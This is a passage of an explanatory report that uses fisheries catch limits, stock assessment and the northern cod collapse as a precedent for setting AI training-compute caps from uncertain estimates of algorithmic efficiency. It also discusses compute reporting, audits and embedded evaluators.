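# Fisheries Stock Assessment and Harvest Control Rules as a Precedent for AI Training Caps Set from Uncertain Estimates

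## What catch limits and training caps have in common

A catch limit is a legal ceiling on the weight of fish that a fleet may take from one population over a fixed period, usually a year. Governments have to base these limits on estimates, because nobody can count a population such as the herring in the Baltic Sea. Scientists make the estimates from surveys, landings and biology, and they often revise them by a third or more when later data come in.

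A training cap is a legal maximum on the amount of computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. Several groups have proposed one to hold back dangerous AI systems. Like a fisheries body, the regulator would work from an estimate. Inspectors can count computation fairly well, but a given amount produces a more capable model each year as training methods improve, and researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens. Fisheries bodies have set binding catch limits under this kind of uncertainty for decades and have left a long record of procedures, some of which failed.

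### Stocks, fishing pressure and reference points

A stock is a population of one species in one area that authorities manage as a unit. Gulf of Riga herring is one stock and central Baltic herring is another. The biomass of a stock is the total weight of its fish, or of its spawning adults alone where scientists say so. Fishing pressure is the share of the biomass that fishers remove in a year. (Assessment scientists normally work with an instantaneous death rate instead, a refinement that the example below leaves out.)

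The numbers in this example are invented, and the growth formula is the simplest one in the textbooks. An unfished stock settles at 200,000 tonnes, the most its food and space can support. Below that level, growth and births exceed natural deaths, and the yearly surplus is 0.4 × B × (1 − B/200,000) tonnes, where B is the biomass in tonnes. The surplus is 15,000 tonnes at a biomass of 150,000 and 20,000 at 100,000, but it falls to 15,000 at 50,000 because fewer fish are left to breed.

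If fishers catch exactly the surplus, the stock stays the same size. The most they can catch year after year is therefore 20,000 tonnes, and only if the stock is at 100,000 tonnes. That catch is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), which US federal regulations define as the largest long-term average catch that a stock can give under prevailing conditions. The corresponding biomass, 100,000 tonnes, is written Bmsy, and the corresponding fishing pressure, 20% a year, is written Fmsy.

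Both are the basis for reference points, the levels at which the management response changes. US rules distinguish "overfishing", which means that the fishing pressure or the catch is too high, from "overfished", which means that the biomass has fallen below a minimum. Regional managers should set that minimum between half of Bmsy and Bmsy. If the minimum is half of Bmsy, the invented stock becomes overfished below 50,000 tonnes.

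Now suppose the latest assessment estimates the biomass at 80,000 tonnes. The catch limit is 20% of that, or 16,000 tonnes. The fleet lands exactly that much, and every boat stays within the limit. Some years later, better data show that the biomass was really 50,000 tonnes, so the fleet had removed 32% of the stock instead of the intended 20%. The catch had also exceeded the surplus by 1,000 tonnes, which left the stock overfished at 49,000 tonnes at the end of the year.

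### From the estimate to the law

In the United States, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries statute, requires annual catch limits that prevent overfishing. Eight regional councils do most of the work of setting these limits, and they reach each one through two intermediate numbers. The first is the overfishing limit (OFL), which NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions*, a guide from the federal fisheries agency, describes as the best estimate of the most that fishers can take in a year without overfishing. The Gulf Council's *Acceptable Biological Catch control rule* (2011) uses the same calculation as the example, applying Fmsy to the estimated biomass. For the invented stock, the OFL is 16,000 tonnes.

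Each council's scientific and statistical committee recommends the second number, the acceptable biological catch (ABC). The ABC may not exceed the OFL, and the agency expects it to be lower in most cases because the OFL is an estimate and may be wrong. Under the regulations, the committee should consider errors in the estimates of biomass and reference points, the age of the last assessment, the choice of model, and how much past assessments have needed revision. If the committee recommends 13,000 tonnes, the council sets the annual catch limit at or below that figure. It might choose 12,500 tonnes, for example, because boats report late or falsely, or for economic and ecological reasons.

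The annual catch limit cannot exceed the acceptable biological catch, which in turn cannot exceed the overfishing limit. If a council sets all three equal without good analysis, its plan may be presumed not to prevent overfishing.

The gap between the overfishing limit (OFL) and the acceptable biological catch (ABC) depends on two judgements, which US guidance assigns to different people. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015) quotes the agency's reasoning that assessing the estimate's uncertainty is a technical matter for scientists, while choosing the acceptable risk of overfishing is a policy issue for the council. The council sets the risk first, and its scientific committee then works out the catch that meets it.

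The European sequence is looser. ICES, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, publishes scientific advice for each stock. The European Commission turns the advice into a proposal, and ministers of the member states adopt a total allowable catch (TAC). The 2027 round for the Baltic Sea shows how much the limits can change between proposal and adoption. In August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Baltic cod faces 88% by-catch cut under stricter EU fishing rules* (2026), the Commission proposed raising the catch limits for sprat by 44% and central Baltic herring by 49%, and cutting the by-catch limit for western cod (cod that boats catch unintentionally while fishing for other species) by 88%. Ministers reached political agreement on 26 October. EUbusiness' *EU Council reaches agreement on 2027 fishing quotas for Baltic Sea* (2026) reports that they accepted the proposed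 sprat increase, raised the herring limit by 71%, and left the cod by-catch limit unchanged.

Of the ten Baltic stocks in the proposal, ministers matched the Commission's figure on four and went higher on six. A limit above the Commission's is not necessarily above the scientists', as with herring, where the 71% was still less than ICES had advised. Western cod is more concerning, because the stock is in poor condition and ministers kept a by-catch limit more than eight times the one proposed.

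### Why a fixed training cap loosens

Training caps are set in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of the run, and with a given method a larger run generally yields a more capable model. As developers find better algorithms and cleaner data, the same capability takes fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways of observing this progress, by tracking either the compute needed to reach a fixed capability or the capability reached with a fixed amount of compute. The rise in capability at fixed compute is the problem for a regulator with a fixed cap, because models trained within the cap can become more capable over time. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about the same training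 compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Epoch AI also gives the definition that ties the two together. Let C be the FLOP used in training, and let A be the efficiency multiplier: how many times less compute a given capability needs now than at a reference date. Effective compute is then

E = A × C.

E is the number of FLOP the old methods would have needed to get the same result. At the reference date, A is 1 and the two quantities are equal.

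Suppose a regulator wants no model to exceed a limit L in effective compute. The condition is A × C ≤ L. Dividing by A gives the cap on the quantity that inspectors can count:

C = L / A.

If the law fixes C, E rises in proportion to A. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute required falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. At the 3-fold rate, A is 3 after one year, so a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP allows effective compute of 3 × 10^24. After four years, it allows 81 times the original amount. To hold E at a limit L of 10^24, the regulator would have to lower the cap to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after the first year, 1.1 × 10^23 after the second, and 1.2 × 10^22 after the fourth. Barnett reaches the same conclusion without the formula, arguing that the threshold must come down once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it.

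The formula is a simplification, and Epoch AI says the same of the picture behind it. It treats A as one number, although an improvement may help large runs more than small ones. It also covers only training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and lists some ways around them. A developer can give a finished model more computing time per answer, which adds capability without adding any training FLOP. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes under 1% of the compute used in its original training. A cap that moves with A addresses the complaint that thresholds become outdated, but it doesn't limit computing time spent after training.

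### The MIRI draft and its rivals

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would limit AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval. The state would report the run in advance with its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect, because many of those are already over the main limit and their owners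 have released them to the public.

The draft requires clusters larger than sixteen H100s to sit in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these Nvidia data-centre chips, which the draft uses as its yardstick, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic efficiency they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years, so a prohibited run on unmonitored chips would be very slow.

Scher and colleagues set the prohibition slightly below the frontier of the time, when DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They chose this level because they expect models under it to be safe with current algorithms and because they want "a buffer against algorithmic progress". The buffer is thin by their own figures. They estimate that required compute has historically fallen 3-fold a year, and at that rate a run at the cap would match DeepSeek-V3 in effective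 compute after twelve months. A cap that followed L / A would fall from 10^24 to the monitoring line of 10^22 in a little over four years. At 10-fold a year, which one writer in Epoch AI's newsletter offers as a personal best guess, that fall would take two years. To guard against algorithmic progress, the draft also bans research that would raise A and includes a procedure for changing the thresholds.

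Other proposals start from very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that name a threshold in FLOP: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) |
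|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The highest prohibition is set at 1,000 times the level of the lowest, a gap equal to about six years of progress at 3-fold a year. Better measurement of A would not close that gap, because it comes from disagreement about where the danger begins and how much risk to accept. This disagreement corresponds to the council's choice of risk in a fishery, not to the committee's estimate.

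### Which quantity matches which

The MIRI draft cites the 1974 ceiling of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests and the warship tonnage limits of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as arms control precedents for its numerical caps. The comparison with fisheries in the next table is this report's own. It uses November 2025 as the reference date, when A equals 1, and treats the draft's 10^24 as the limit L.

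| Fishery | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Catch in tonnes | Training FLOP, C |
| Estimated biomass, B | Inverse of the efficiency multiplier, 1/A |
| Highest acceptable fishing pressure, Fmsy | Limit on effective compute, L |
| OFL = Fmsy × B | Best-estimate cap, L × 1/A |
| ABC, at or below the OFL | Best-estimate cap less an uncertainty buffer |
| Annual catch limit or TAC | Training cap as adopted in law |

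A total allowable catch (TAC) limits a whole fleet's landings in a year, but a training cap limits each model separately, no matter how many there are.

A catch limit comes out too high when scientists overestimate the biomass, but a training cap comes out too high when they underestimate A, because the formula in the second row divides by A. If a regulator believes that A is 3 when it is really 9, the cap of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP allows effective compute of 3 × 10^24, three times the intended limit. In logarithms, ln OFL = ln Fmsy + ln B and ln C = ln L − ln A, so overestimating B by some factor raises the catch limit by that factor, and overestimating A lowers the training cap by that factor. A regulator who treats L as given can therefore reuse, without changes, the fisheries arithmetic for measuring such an error and leaving room for it.

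That is a large proviso, because there is no history from which to estimate L. Fisheries scientists estimate Fmsy, with error, from the biology of the stock and its response to past fishing. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they chose a low number for that reason.

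## Collecting the data: surveys, observers and industry reports

An assessment of a fish stock draws on two kinds of data. Government scientists produce one kind themselves, by sending out research vessels to sample the stock. Fishing companies produce the other in the ordinary course of business, as records of what they caught and where. Either can yield an index, a number that ought to rise and fall in proportion to the stock:

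I = q × B.

Here B is the biomass and q is the catchability, the share of the stock that one standard unit of fishing catches. Nobody knows q exactly, but that hardly matters while q stays constant, because a 30% fall in the index I then means a 30% fall in B. If q gradually rises, the index can stay level while the stock shrinks.

### Why catch rates can mislead

For a trawl survey, scientists divide the stock's range into zones, usually by depth, and pick stations at random within each. At every station, the vessel tows the same net at the same speed for the same time. The crew counts and weighs the catch and collects ear bones, whose growth rings show each fish's age. Scientists multiply the average catch per tow in each zone by the zone's area and add up the results. Using the same gear holds q steady, and choosing stations at random stops the crew from going where the fishing is best.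 But ship time is expensive, so each survey includes few tows and the results vary widely from year to year.

The fishery supplies far more data at little cost. Ports weigh the landings, and skippers record in logbooks where they fished, for how long and what they caught. Dividing catch by effort gives the catch per unit of effort, or catch rate. A trawler that takes 60 tonnes in 50 hours has a catch rate of 1.2 tonnes an hour. Scientists can correct for known differences between boats, gear types, areas and seasons, but not for changes that the records leave out. *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) describes how Canadian scientists made these corrections for cod.

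Catch rates can rise while a stock shrinks, as an invented example shows. A fishing ground is divided into 100 equal squares, each holding 1,000 tonnes of cod, and a trawler in any of them catches 1 tonne an hour. Ten years later the stock has fallen from 100,000 tonnes to 40,000. The remaining cod have gathered in 40 squares, still at 1,000 tonnes each, and the other 60 are empty. The skippers know which squares hold fish and work only there, and better nets and sonar have raised each boat's hourly catch by 20%. The catch rate is now 1.2 tonnes an hour, although the stock has fallen by 60%.

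If a research vessel towed its old net for an hour in each of 20 random squares, it would find fish in about eight of them. Its average catch would fall from 1 tonne per tow to 0.4, matching the true decline. By chance, it might easily find fish in six squares or ten, an error of 25% either way. More tows would shrink that error, whereas adding logbooks from the same boats would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

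### The collapse of northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland, and Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, describe the fishery as once the largest cod fishery in the world. Canada extended its fishing jurisdiction to 200 nautical miles in 1977, and a largely Canadian fleet took over from foreign trawlers. Government scientists then assessed the stock with a model that rebuilds past numbers of fish from the catch at each age. The model is weakest for the latest years, so they calibrated it with an index. Their choice of index changed repeatedly:

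| Assessment | Data used to calibrate the model |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Trawlers' catch rates only |
| 1984 | Catch rates and survey in separate runs, results averaged |
| 1988 | Both in one model, the survey with seven times the weight |
| 1989 | Separate runs again, results averaged |
| 1990 and 1991 | Both in one model, with catch rates split by age |
| January 1992 | As in 1990 |
| May and June 1992 | Survey only |

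In 1988 the survey had seven times the weight of the trawler data because it put more numbers into the calculation. It provided a figure for each age of fish, while the trawlers provided only a single total.

In 1994 the biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers pointed out that the commercial data implied a tripling of the stock between 1978 and 1988, while the surveys showed little change. They named reliance on commercial catch rates as one of two main causes of the overfishing. Murphy and Shelton reject much of this, but they agree that the catch rates were badly misleading at the end. Between 1988 and 1990 the trawlers' index rose while the stock was falling. The boats were fishing dense shoals in a small area, and they may also have become better at catching fish.

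*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that the share of survey tows that caught less than 100 kg of cod rose from 76% to 97% between 1981 and 1992, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. The share that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992. Cod were becoming scarce everywhere except in a few dense shoals, which is where trawlers would choose to fish.

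The surveys were not reliable either. In 1986 the survey index jumped while catch rates barely moved, and later reconstructions match the catch rates. That one result inflated the 1987 assessment, and scientists revised their estimate of the stock downwards in 1988 and again in January 1989. Later the survey showed large numbers of young fish born in 1986 and 1987, which disappeared from the data at ages five and six. Murphy and Shelton attribute most of the overestimates of 1991 and 1992 to these missing fish.

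The area a survey covers matters as much as how it samples. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (2000) describes a southward shift in the early 1990s that left about 450,000 tonnes of cod in the south, at four times the densities of the 1980s. Every index there rose, including the trawl survey's, while the stock as a whole declined, so a survey confined to the south would have been as misleading as the logbooks.

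The trawlers' catch rates finally fell steeply in 1991. Scientists assessed the stock three times in the first half of 1992 and stopped using the catch rates after the January meeting. Canada closed the fishery that July. The closure also ended the collection of offshore catch rates, at a time when people wanted to know whether the cod were recovering.

Walters and Maguire (1996) argue in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* that overoptimistic assessments led managers to set catch limits too high. They also accepted Hutchings and Myers's finding that the catch rate varied with roughly the 0.4 to 0.5 power of stock size. At a power of 0.5, a 75% fall in the stock produces only a 50% fall in the catch rate. Murphy and Shelton instead found that the index used in the assessments was roughly proportional to stock size up to 1988, after which the relationship broke down.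 *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* similarly concludes that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years but that the assumed relationship was not a significant factor in the collapse.

Murphy and Shelton worked for the government department that had made the assessments, and they judged the catch rates against a reconstruction calibrated with the survey alone, which favours the survey. Their year-by-year account is still more convincing than the claim that scientists relied on the boats' catch rates and ignored the survey. By 1988 the assessments already gave the survey most of the weight. For a regulator, the more useful finding is that the catch rates were a tolerable guide to the stock for a decade and then failed during the decline, when managers most needed them.

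### Checking what the industry reports

Skippers may misreport their catches, so many fisheries put trained observers on board to record the catch independently, including the fish that the crew throws back. For northern cod, government scientists analysed 29,864 trawl sets that observers had recorded on Canadian trawlers between 1980 and 1989, about 71% of them from the last three years. Murphy and Shelton report that the scientists applied the same kind of statistical corrections as for the logbooks and got very similar results.

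The comparison suggests that the trawlers' index was misleading for reasons other than false entries. Observers and skippers recorded the same fishing in the same places, and even accurate records of that fishing gave a poor picture of the stock. The analysis could not show whether skippers fished differently when an observer was aboard.

If crews behave differently when an observer is aboard, scaling up from the observed trips gives the wrong total. In a hypothetical fleet that makes 100 trips, observers join 20 and see crews discard half a tonne of cod per trip, so scientists estimate 50 tonnes for the fleet. On the other 80 trips, crews discard 1.5 tonnes per trip, so the true total is 130 tonnes. With observers on 50 trips, the estimate would still be 50 tonnes, but the true total would be 100. Higher coverage reduces the error only because fewer trips go unobserved.

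Electronic monitoring removes this difference by recording every trip. Cameras cover the deck, a satellite receiver logs the boat's position, and winch sensors show when the crew is hauling. Watching all the footage would cost too much, so reviewers usually check a random sample against the logbook. In British Columbia's hook-and-line groundfish fishery, which adopted this system in 2006, they check about a tenth of the hauls. Skippers don't know which hauls will be checked, so they have a reason to log all of them accurately. Cameras can't collect the ear bones that scientists use to determine a fish's age, so people still have to sample the catch.

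Some misreporting is deliberate. Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest fishing businesses in the north-eastern United States, pleaded guilty in 2017 to falsifying records for about 780,000 pounds (355 tonnes) of fish. He had reported species with tight quotas as more plentiful ones such as haddock. Regulators check a boat's reports against those of the dealer who buys its fish, but Rafael owned both the boats and the dealership. A federal court sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

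More often the records are incomplete. The Newfoundland catch database that Murphy and Shelton examined held close to two million entries. In the years before the closure, only 28% to 69% of entries included the hours fished, and 31% to 74% included the species the skipper was after. Scientists couldn't recover this information later. They also had no way to work out fishing effort for boats under 35 feet, which accounted for most of the inshore total.

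An assessment can also leave out catches made across a border. Ianelli, McGilliard and Wassermann (2025) note in *Research and developments on the eastern Bering Sea walleye pollock stock assessment* that pollock on the American and Russian sides of the Bering Sea are generally recognised as one stock. Russian boats have in some years caught 20% to 45% as much as American ones, yet the American model excludes their catch. American estimates of the number of fish are on average 2.9 times the Russian ones, a gap that Ianelli and colleagues attribute to survey coverage, the models and management. All three outside reviewers asked for the model to be tested with the Russian catch included.

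### Training compute seen from outside

AI companies usually keep the FLOP totals of their training runs secret, so outsiders have had to estimate them from spending, prices and chip purchases. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with under 10^26 FLOP. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

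Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, had made one such estimate, putting the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan named no models, but Nesov thinks several in that series probably fall under the 10^26 line, which would make his estimate at least three times too high. The number format may explain part of the error. Nesov had assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which older chips run about twice as fast as 16-bit, and now thinks 16-bit more likely. Estimating FLOP from chips and hours requires knowing which format the developer used, much as interpreting a catch rate requires a record of the kind of boat used.

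Spending is no better a guide to individual models. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money also pays for experiments and serving customers, so the total doesn't show how large any one training run was.

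These errors matter for a cap even if inspectors count every new run exactly, because estimates of the efficiency multiplier, A, depend on the compute totals of past models. If researchers think that a new model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP when it took 10^26, they underestimate A threefold, and the cap comes out three times too high. If they also overestimated the older model they compare it with by the same factor, the two errors would cancel, just as a constant q cancels out of a survey index, but there is no reason to expect outside guesses to be that consistent.

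Industry reports have already affected a threshold in practice. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a compute threshold alone can miss strong models, and that the company has recommended 10^25 instead since June.

### Audited accounts and resident evaluators

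*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes replacing guesswork with audited accounts of compute use. Each company would log the GPU-hours used by every computing job (one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour), along with the chip type, time, person responsible and purpose. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, sort them by use and publish each use's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's example, 64% of the compute goes to research and development that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% sits idle. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had counted as unrelated to capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the whole account.

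Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development. They argue that further safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to misreport. The figure is a projection, not the result of a trial audit.

Whether an uncertainty of 6% is small enough depends on the cap. At the speed that the MIRI draft treaty assumes for H100 chips, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes roughly 280,000 GPU-hours. A company with 100,000 such chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the 6% applies to that total, the uncertainty is about 2 million GPU-hours, enough for seven runs at the draft's limit of 10^24. Under the limit of 10^27 in two rival proposals, 2 million GPU-hours would be less than 1% of a single run. Published company-wide shares could therefore help verify a high cap, but for a low cap an auditor would have to check individual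 runs. The internal logs could make that possible because they would tie each job to its owner, code and data.

The shares also depend on how people classify the work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will be exact and prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities research. A cap on each model's training FLOP largely avoids this problem, because an inspector only needs to know which jobs went into the model.

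Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators resembles an observer programme more closely, because outside specialists work inside the company with access like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started this work. It said some information, "like compute or training information", is too commercially sensitive to publish, so evaluators see it instead and report their conclusions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says evaluators will also monitor how it allocates compute.

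EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have this access. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain details. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), lists model architecture among these. That could matter for a cap, because a common check estimates FLOP by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) and then by six. If Anthropic has the parameter count removed, readers can't repeat the calculation and have to trust the evaluators' total.

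A fisheries observer follows a government protocol and fills in the same form on every boat. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic's arrangement is also voluntary, and data from volunteers may not represent other companies. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, its records would overstate A for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal-style legislation for frontier AI, which could extend coverage to companies that would not volunteer.

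### The record to demand first

A regulator setting a cap should first require companies to report the training FLOP of every large model, run by run, with the chip type, number format and hours behind each total. The law would set the cap in training FLOP, and no one can estimate A well without that figure. Companies that meter their chips already hold most of this information, so collecting it should cost little compared with a research survey. The regulator could keep the figures confidential, as long as an independent inspector checks them against the chip logs. The Newfoundland database is a reason to make every field compulsory from the start.

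The demand should also cover past models, back to the reference date for A. When Canada closed the cod fishery, it lost the offshore catch rates, and a ban on large training runs would likewise end new data from above the cap. Developers may also delete old logs unless the law requires them to keep the records.

With verified FLOP totals, the regulator would still be in the same position as the scientists with 29,864 accurately observed trawl sets. The totals record what companies did, not how capable the resulting models are. The regulator's second demand should therefore be access to the models, so that it can give each one the same tests under the same conditions, as a research vessel tows the same net every year. The tests come second only because a score can't be turned into an estimate of A until someone knows how much compute produced it.

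## Estimating a fish stock and the error in the estimate

A survey index shows whether a stock is growing or shrinking, but managers need a figure in tonnes to set a catch limit. As Kell, Mosqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence*, point out, nobody can observe biomass or fishing pressure directly, so scientists have to infer both with a model. The simplest kind treats the whole stock as one quantity:

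B(t+1) = B(t) + r × B(t) × (1 − B(t)/K) − C(t).

B(t) is the biomass at the start of year t, and C(t) is the catch during that year. K is the carrying capacity, the size at which an unfished stock settles. r is the yearly rate at which a very small stock would grow, before crowding slows it. The middle term is the yearly surplus from the invented stock at the start of this report, for which K was 200,000 tonnes and r was 0.4. In this model Fmsy is half of r, so the overfishing limit (OFL) is r/2 times the current biomass.

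That example took r and K as known. In practice an analyst has to work them out from the catches and the survey.

### Fitting the model by hand

Suppose a fleet begins fishing an untouched stock and takes 40,000 tonnes in each of three years. A research vessel catches 100 kg per tow before the fishing starts, then 82, 68 and 55 kg in the following years. The survey shows only relative changes in the stock, but the fleet's catch can be used to convert them to tonnes. Removing the first 40,000 tonnes lowered the survey's catch per tow by 18%, so the stock must have started at roughly 40,000 / 0.18, or 222,000 tonnes.

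To refine the guess, the analyst picks trial values of r and K, runs the equation forward and compares the predicted index with the survey. With r = 0.4 and K = 200,000 tonnes, the stock starts at K, so the first year's surplus is zero and the catch of 40,000 tonnes cuts the biomass to 160,000. In the second year the surplus is 0.4 × 160,000 × (1 − 0.8) = 12,800 tonnes, and the biomass falls to 160,000 + 12,800 − 40,000 = 132,800. In the third year the surplus is about 17,800 tonnes, and the same catch reduces the biomass to about 110,600. If the catchability q is 0.0005 kg per tow for each tonne of fish, the predicted index for these four biomasses is 100, 80, 66 and 55 kg per tow.

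A computer repeats this for a great many combinations of r, K and q and keeps the one that misses the survey by the least. The difficulty is that very different combinations can fit about equally well:

| Year | Survey (kg per tow) | Biomass if r = 0.4, K = 200,000 | Predicted index | Biomass if r = 0.1, K = 250,000 | Predicted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200,000 | 100 | 250,000 | 100 |
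| 2 | 82 | 160,000 | 80 | 210,000 | 84 |
| 3 | 68 | 132,800 | 66 | 173,400 | 69 |
| 4 | 55 | 110,600 | 55 | 138,700 | 55 |

Both versions come within about 2 kg of the survey every year, and no real survey is precise enough to distinguish them. The two estimates of current biomass differ by only 25%. But the OFL is 22,100 tonnes for the fast-growing stock and 6,900 tonnes for the slow-growing one, because the slow-growing stock can sustain only a quarter as much fishing pressure.

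Managers can learn very little from three years of steady decline about how fast a stock can grow back. If they cut the catch to 10,000 tonnes, the first stock would grow by 9% in a year while the second would still shrink by 3%, and after a few years the survey would show which was real.

### What larger models add and what they assume

Most assessments of important stocks use age-structured models, which track the number of fish at each age. This year's three-year-olds are last year's two-year-olds, minus those that were caught or died of other causes. The models can therefore use the ages that scientists read from ear bones, and they can follow an unusually large group of young fish as it grows up. They also account for nets catching some ages more readily than others.

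All this detail adds more unknowns than analysts can estimate from the data, so they fix some in advance. The most important is natural mortality, M, the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing. An M of 0.2 means 18% of an unfished group dies each year, and an M of 0.4 means 33%. After five years, 368 of 1,000 fish would be alive at the lower rate and 135 at the higher. If old fish are scarce in the samples, the fleet may have caught them, they may have died naturally, or they may live where the nets miss them. Data on catches and ages often fit all three explanations, which imply very different stocks.

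Quillback rockfish off California show how much can depend on this choice. A 2021 assessment with limited data estimated that the stock had fallen below the threshold at which US law treats it as overfished. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on Groundfish Management* (2025), a fuller assessment in 2025 estimated a similar trajectory, but one that never fell below that threshold. It put the spawning stock at 43.5% of its unfished level, above the management target of 40%. The new assessment had more data, but when the analysts changed one thing at a time, they found that growth and natural mortality were the key differences. They still had to set M by choosing a maximum age for the species, and the committee lists that choice among the major remaining uncertainties.

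### Why one model understates its error

An assessment normally comes with a computed error. Scientists usually compute it from how quickly the fit to the data gets worse as the estimates move away from their best values. If a slightly larger biomass would fit the data much worse, the computed error is small. The error is often expressed as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the estimate.

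This calculation covers only the quantities that the model estimates. An analyst who fixes M at 0.2 gets the error that would apply if M were exactly 0.2 and the rest of the model's structure were correct.

Kell and colleagues illustrate the problem with albacore tuna in the Indian Ocean. The commission that manages the stock had drawn up 1,440 versions of its assessment by varying seven inputs, including natural mortality (five settings between 0.2 and 0.4) and the boats' catchability (level or rising by 1% a year). Kell and colleagues compared the spread of these versions with the computed error of the single version the commission considered most plausible. That version's error range mostly indicated enough fish and moderate fishing, while the 1,440 versions tended to show an overfished stock under too much fishing pressure. The comparison shows that the preferred version's error range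 left out much of what scientists disagreed about. It doesn't prove that the tuna were in trouble, because the commission did not regard all the versions as equally likely.

### Seventeen stocks, 81 assessments

The Pacific Council manages federal fisheries off Washington, Oregon and California. When a new law required it to allow for scientific uncertainty, its advisers needed a measure that included such disagreements. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) derived one from the council's past assessments. Different teams had assessed the same stocks several times, and each full assessment estimated biomass for past years as well as the current one. Comparing those estimates shows how much they vary when people change the model, the fixed inputs, the data, the software or the reviewers.

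The most striking example is Pacific whiting, a relative of cod, which scientists had assessed 15 times in 18 years and which was among the council's most data-rich stocks. Their estimates of its 1985 spawning biomass ranged from 1.2 million to 5.9 million tonnes. Every assessment was estimating the same 1985 population, so the fivefold range came entirely from differences in data and methods.

Ralston and colleagues collected 81 assessments of 17 stocks, of which 15 were groundfish and two, Pacific sardine and Pacific mackerel, live near the surface. They left out routine updates, in which analysts add new data but may change little else. They kept only the last 20 years of each biomass series, because catch limits depend on recent biomass.

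An invented example shows how they calculate sigma, the standard deviation of the error on a natural-log scale. Suppose three assessments put a stock's biomass in 2005 at 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000 tonnes. The average of the natural logarithms of these estimates is the logarithm of 100,000, and the three logarithms differ from it by −0.223, 0 and 0.223. Adding the squared differences and dividing by two (one less than the number of assessments) gives 0.050, and sigma is the square root of that, 0.22. Logarithms suit this calculation because an estimate that is too high by a factor of 1.25 then counts the same as one that is too low by that factor.

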